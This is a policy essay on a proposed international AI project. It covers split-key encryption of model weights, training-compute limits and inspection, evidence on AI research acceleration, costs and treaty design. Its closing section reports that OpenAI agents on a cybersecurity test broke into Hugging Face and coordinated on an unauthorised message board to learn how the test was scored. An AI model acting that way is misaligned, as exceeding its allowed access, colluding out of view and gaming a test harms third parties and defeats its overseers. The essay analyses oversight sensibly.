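MacAskill's third safeguard is to encrypt the weights so that no one can unlock them unless six of the nine founders agree. Engineers would scramble the file with a secret number, the key, and give each founder a piece of information about it.

In a smaller example, suppose the key is 7 and any two founders should be able to recover it. An engineer draws a straight line that starts at 7 on the vertical axis and rises by 3 with each step to the right. The first founder gets the point at height 10, the second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. A founder with one point cannot, because countless lines pass through it. To require six founders, the engineer uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use an enormous key and a form of arithmetic that keeps five founders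 together from learning anything about the key.

The mathematics of splitting a key into shares dates from 1979, and engineers trust it. ICANN already uses it for the root of the naming system, which carries a digital signature so that computers can detect forged entries. Seven volunteers from around the world hold shares of a backup key, and restoring the key takes five of them.

The weights are vulnerable when the model is in use, because it cannot answer questions while they are encrypted. Every data centre that serves customers therefore needs an unencrypted copy in its chips' memory. Once six founders had agreed to the first use, the host government could copy the weights from that memory. Throughout training, the weights are unencrypted and changing, so the country hosting the training may be able to copy them without the key.

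Some newer chips are designed to prevent this by unlocking the weights inside a protected area that the data centre's operator cannot read. This makes spying harder, but in October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The manufacturers do not claim to defend against people who can open the machine, as a host government always can.

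A divided key would therefore protect a model well in storage but poorly while it was running. It would help most against outside thieves, or against a member that hosted no data centres. Departing members would also have an advantage because their engineers would already have passes to the building. Belfield cites a finding by the research institute RAND that in 2024 no AI company could reliably stop criminal groups or its own insiders from stealing its weights.

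A treaty could require a departing member to delete its copies, but nobody could prove that it had. The member's engineers would also remember how the project prepared its data and trained its models. Whether they could build a competing model at home would depend on how much computing power they needed, which now looks like much less than MacAskill assumed in his draft treaty.

### A limit that most of Anthropic's models fall under

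Under the draft treaty, members need approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. They must also accept inspections to show that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Countries outside the project lose their good standing if they attempt such a run without permission.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A member of MacAskill's project could have trained any of the models below 10^26 without asking permission, because they used less than a tenth of the project's limit.

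The difference is large enough to change what inspectors would have to look for. The figures below are based on chips like Nvidia's H100, each assumed to do 400 trillion useful operations a second, draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and cost $2 an hour.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $1.4 billion |
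| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $14 million |

A data centre drawing 450 megawatts uses as much electricity as a medium-sized city and would be hard to hide from satellites or a power company. One drawing 45 megawatts looks like many ordinary commercial data centres. A country willing to wait a year could train the same model with about 8,000 chips.

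At the same speed per chip, EFAI's planned 100 million GPU hours a year would provide about 7 × 10^26 operations over five years. The seven governments could use all five years' computing on one model without reaching the limit, although newer chips would perform more operations per hour.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. The post's main worry is a plan to let everyone publish improvements in training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every data centre large enough to use them. If smaller data centres are enough, published methods could help a secret project.

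Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the news is less serious. Kaplan's statement covered most of the models, so the most capable ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that one of them took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods might now achieve the same result with a third of that. He expects Anthropic's next big model to need around 1.5 × 10^27, which would exceed the treaty's limit.

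If Nesov is right, the limit could stop a country from overtaking the project with larger training runs, but not from matching a model that the project built a year or two earlier, which can still be dangerous. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 3 × 10^25 in two years, a thirtieth of the limit.

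MacAskill would let the project adjust the limit as methods improve, so it could lower it to 10^25. Inspectors would then have to watch every site with a few thousand chips, including sites run by universities and companies with no interest in AGI. Belfield foresaw this difficulty, writing that his plan assumed computing power would continue to drive progress and would make much less sense if training methods improved sharply.

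### What inspectors could measure instead

Training runs have become a poor guide because developers use so much of their computing power for other things. According to You, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 1.4 per cent of that. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and testing ideas before the final run.

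Inspectors could count all the computing power that a developer uses for research. Under a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, companies would report how they use their chips and independent auditors would check the reports. Governments or the companies themselves would then cap the share of computing power used to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The company in its example starts with a share of 64 per cent.

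The same approach could suit a joint project, because a member building a rival would need a lot of computing power for experiments even if its final run was small. But someone would have to decide which experiments count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss some that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest rule is to count everything an AI company does. A government might accept that rule for a company but would be very unlikely to accept it for its universities and hospitals.

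Cheating is also easier than the basic version of the plan allows for. In their full proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that simple reports would not be reliable enough once companies had strong reasons to hide their research. They think stricter audits could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. Belfield describes one possible check, in which auditors send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run.

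These checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. They could audit members that had let them in, but they couldn't collect reports from a secret data centre or send it puzzles. A register of every advanced chip, from the factory onwards, would narrow the search, but it would miss chips that countries bought before it existed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the models instead, with common limits on pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and models usually become more capable as it falls. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could cheat. For example, they could build a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but still be extremely capable.

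Kaplan objects that the later stages of training now matter too much. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses were almost identical, but their scores on a broad index of ability rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. Each company also measures loss on its own text, so a treaty could not simply set one number for everyone.

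Kaplan would combine an index of ability with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors working in the company would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to let several organisations place evaluators there. These checks would suit a contractor hired by a joint project, because the project's members could insist on access, but they would do little to find a model that a member had trained in secret.

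### Why a fast-growing lead weakens earlier promises

Before a project starts, the leading country needs its partners' money, chips and cooperation, so it has good reason to promise that it will respect their votes. If it then gets far ahead, it needs them less, but the penalty for breaking the promise stays the same. The partners can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt the promise from the beginning.

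How serious the problem is depends on the speed of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. She concludes that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress there compared with before it contributed much to the research. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, naively extrapolating would put superintelligence within a year.

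Suppose the United States left the joint project when its research was running at twice the old speed, and that speed doubled again after six months. It would make a year's worth of progress at the old speed in the first six months and two years' worth in the next six, three times as much as a partner still working at the old speed. An embargo on new chips would take about six months to halve the computing power the country would otherwise have had, so the United States might make its most important gains before the embargo slowed it much.

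METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because the company had also greatly increased its computing power for research. If he is right, a breakaway country would still need more chips to speed up, so the embargo would be more effective.

The partners would still do better to rely on arrangements that take effect before anyone has a large lead. They could insist that their half of the data centres be running before the first large training run. They could also set a fixed date for the permanent treaty, rather than one that depends on when AGI arrives.

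Rapid progress would have the opposite effect on the smaller members, giving them a strong commercial reason to stay. A country that left with a copy of the weights would soon have an outdated model and no access to the next one. The copy could still do as much harm as it could on the day the country left, though.

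## Could a joint project keep up with the speed and cost of frontier AI?

Fast progress might stop a joint project's smaller members from leaving, but it would also make the project harder to start in time. Governments took two years to agree on Intelsat and 21 to agree on ITER, then waited years more for results. The last column below shows when each step would end if it started in December 2026.

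| Venture | Step | Time taken | Same interval from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | American law to interim treaty, 1962–64 | 2 years | Late 2028 |
| Intelsat | American law to global coverage, 1962–69 | 7 years | Late 2033 |
| ICANN | Announcement to end of the US contract, 2014–16 | 2½ years | Mid-2029 |
| Genome project | Start to finished sequence, 1990–2003 | 13 years | 2039 |
| ITER | First proposal to treaty, 1985–2006 | 21 years | 2047 |
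| ITER | First proposal to planned full operation, 1985–2039 | 54 years | 2080 |

Only Intelsat's timetable looks usable for frontier AI, and Intelsat had unusual advantages. According to Forethought, the United States was in a hurry, partly because telephone companies planned to expand transatlantic cable capacity by 1966, which might have left the satellites short of customers. Within a month of the 1962 Act, American officials decided to keep the UN out of the talks, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would stall them. COMSAT also ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the treaty. A joint AI project could save time in the same way by hiring an existing developer, as MacAskill proposes, so that its members would be waiting mainly for the treaty.

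The genome project's rule on daily data release took effect even faster, within about two months, because the NIH could make it a condition of its grants. The leading AI companies don't depend on government grants, so no government could impose a rule on them through grant terms alone.

### How fast is AI moving?

The best outside measurement of the pace of frontier AI is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. If that rate continued, models would improve about as much during two years of treaty talks as they previously did in four. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported in April that three of four measures showed strong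 evidence of an earlier acceleration, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

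The forecasters' own record is one reason for caution, because their estimates have moved a long way in three months and could move back. In April one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The forecasters now infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, but in August even their most aggressive model gave that less than a 4 per cent chance.

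METR's estimate is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. At 1.4 times the old rate, AI would advance as much during two years of talks as it used to in 2.8 years. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers.

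AI may perform worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. The trends implied that by September the best models could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that would take a person about 27 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes. However, Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

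Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as they think. In informal polls, they reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli considers a sevenfold speed-up, the figure he had earlier used to explain METR's result. His numbers imply that research speed rises with the square root of headcount, so matching that speed-up would take 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its AI, which he does not find credible. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 per cent of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

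Automating AI research also might not lead quickly to AI that outperforms people at everything else. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he used to, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop each advance from speeding up the next.

On Intelsat's schedule, negotiators starting now would sign in late 2028. If the AI Futures forecasters are right, one country's companies would by then have had superhuman AI researchers for a year or more, and its partners would have little left to bargain with. If the sceptics are right, two years may be quick enough. Governments would find it hard to tell who was right, because the companies' best models are not public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could see a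 single jump and otherwise unchanged progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Governments considering a joint project should therefore ask for access to internal data before they settle the timetable.

### What it costs to compete

EFAI's private founders have pledged €160 million a year. The public computing time would be worth another €200 million a year at €2 an hour, for a total of about $415 million at $1.15 to the euro. By Josh You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending was growing fourfold a year. Assuming steady growth, Anthropic spent about $26 billion over the twelve months to September, more than sixty times EFAI's yearly resources. It would spend about $100 billion over the next twelve months, while EFAI's budget would stay the same.

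Staff are expensive as well. OpenAI reportedly granted shares worth an average of about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that rate, all of EFAI's private money would pay for about 120 people. It will have to attract researchers instead with open publication, unusual projects and the chance to stay in Europe.

Some European advocates had asked for much more. Before the present Commission took office in December 2024, Reddel and Pataki estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a European laboratory would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units to compete by 2026. Each unit contains two AI chips, for a total of 400,000, about 35 times as many as EFAI's allowance would keep in use. They warned that catching up would cost more the longer Europe waited.

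A single training run is cheaper than these totals suggest. EFAI's yearly allowance is enough for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. But a company runs many experiments before it knows what to train, and EFAI could not afford experiments on that scale. It could repeat a known recipe, but the leading companies keep theirs secret.

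A coalition that included the United States could afford to compete. If the project cost $1 trillion, the eight partners in MacAskill's plan would pay $150 billion for their 15 per cent, which is less than 1 per cent of their combined annual GDP. That would still far exceed what governments have spent on earlier joint ventures. Intelsat's first $200 million is worth about $2 billion today, or less than three weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing. Europe's entire contribution to ITER, €25.8 billion, would cover about nine months of that spending. Legislatures can also withdraw funding, as Congress did when it cut its 2008 funding for ITER by more than 90 per cent. Missing a year's payment would do far more damage in AI, where the leader's spending quadruples annually.

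### Can a late, smaller project matter?

Celera started eight years after the public genome project but published its draft genome at the same time. Commonwealth Fusion Systems may reach ITER's best-known goal more than ten years before ITER. Both companies drew on the public project's work and had a newer tool than the one the public project had planned around, a faster sequencing machine for Celera and a stronger magnet for Commonwealth.

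EFAI would be the latecomer in AI, but without either advantage. The leading companies publish much less than the genome laboratories did. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping other developers. The companies also buy new chips every year, so they are not tied to an old design as ITER is to its magnets.

AI developers that fall behind can still recover. Tadepalli, like many observers, had stopped counting Google DeepMind among the leaders, but its newest Gemini models have closed much of the gap between publicly released models. He takes this as evidence that better internal models don't guarantee a lasting lead. But Google makes its own AI chips and has enormous revenue, so its recovery is poor evidence that a laboratory with EFAI's budget could do the same.

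EFAI's better chance is to pick a different target, as SPARC's designers did when they chose a smaller machine instead of another ITER. The EFAI founders' interest in robots and in models that learn how the physical world behaves suggests such a target. A discovery in either area would not need the largest training run, at least at first.

A project can also be useful without leading. Drug companies knew that Celera's data would be free within two years because the public laboratories were close behind, and this limited what Celera could sell. A public laboratory that released good models a year behind the leading companies could have a similar effect on AI prices. Chinese companies already release capable models for free, so EFAI's models would mainly help customers, such as ministries and hospitals, that did not want to depend on China or the United States.

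### Deciding a few things now and the rest later

Intelsat's founders saved time by leaving some of the hardest questions for later. Nineteen countries signed an interim treaty, which required the permanent one to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the founders' investments and give all its parties a part in making policy. Forethought suggests that an AI project could likewise begin with a few founders who have full access to the technology, and admit others later with limited access. This is probably the only way to write a treaty in two years or less.

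The weakness of an interim agreement is that members can later renegotiate only what they can still change. Intelsat's permanent agreements let members take control away from COMSAT, but by then the satellites were already in geostationary orbit and nobody wanted to start again. In a joint AI project, the early decisions would include which goals to train into the first models that do AI research, and whether to release any weights. If those models help to train their successors, a flaw or a hidden loyalty could carry over into later models. Nobody can recall released weights. MacAskill's interim period could last until five years after AGI arrives. Even if the current pace only held steady, those five years would bring as much progress as ten years at the old speed.

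Under Intelsat's interim rules, the voting threshold dropped after 60 days for decisions on the first global satellites, which were a lasting choice, but not for later improvements. An AI treaty should do the opposite. It could require the most votes for decisions nobody can undo, and leave budgets, profit shares and contracts to a simple majority, because a permanent treaty can change those. The drawback is more vetoes at the beginning, when the project is most pressed for time and the United States has the least reason to accept them.

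MacAskill's deadline also depends on everyone agreeing that AGI has arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests how hard agreement could be. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data, and governments with less access and more at stake would argue longer.

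### When being slow helps

Some people want a joint project because it could slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

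One developer's pause may have delayed dangerous capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days. When one developer pauses, its competitors do not have to stop, and its own researchers can continue with smaller experiments and existing models.

Rules that cover every new model would do more. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They consider even 126 days a small delay, because researchers would meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

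A joint project with no strong competitors could stop training altogether, but only until an outsider caught up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A coalition of democracies would start with about that lead, and MacAskill's larger training runs might extend it. The lead could also shrink suddenly. The AI Futures forecasters think China could probably steal the training methods and perhaps the weights. The pauses of a few months that MacAskill wants seem possible with such a lead. But Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which he concludes would probably require an agreement with China. A joint project that still had strong competitors would gain almost nothing from stopping, because it would mostly just fall behind.

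Slowness also helps only if the members use the time well. ITER's delays came largely from an unfinished design and divided contracts, and they did not make its engineers more careful. In 2022 workers installed the first module even though the French regulator had already withheld permission to weld the vessel, and they had to remove it for repairs the next year. In MacAskill's draft treaty, the partners could sometimes block the release of a finished model, but Washington's majority would decide the size of training runs. The partners could therefore delay sales but not the research that worried them.

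### Rule-breaking by the technology itself

Intelsat, ICANN, ITER and the genome project had to guard against governments and companies that broke the rules, but their satellites, magnets and sequencing machines did only what operators told them to do. AI agents have already broken their operators' rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

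Committees could not respond to an incident like this fast enough. Intelsat's interim rules allowed 60 days for disagreements over some decisions, and ICANN's community can take about 70 days to reject a budget. A joint AI project would have to let the staff on duty shut down a model immediately and justify the decision to the members afterwards. Restarting the model could require a vote, so it would stay off while the members investigated and debated.

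Dividing the data centres among several countries would make incidents harder to investigate. If agents in a Canadian data centre broke into one in Japan, investigators would need records from both, and either government might refuse to release its own on security grounds. The treaty should give a single team access to all the records from the day the first data centre opens.
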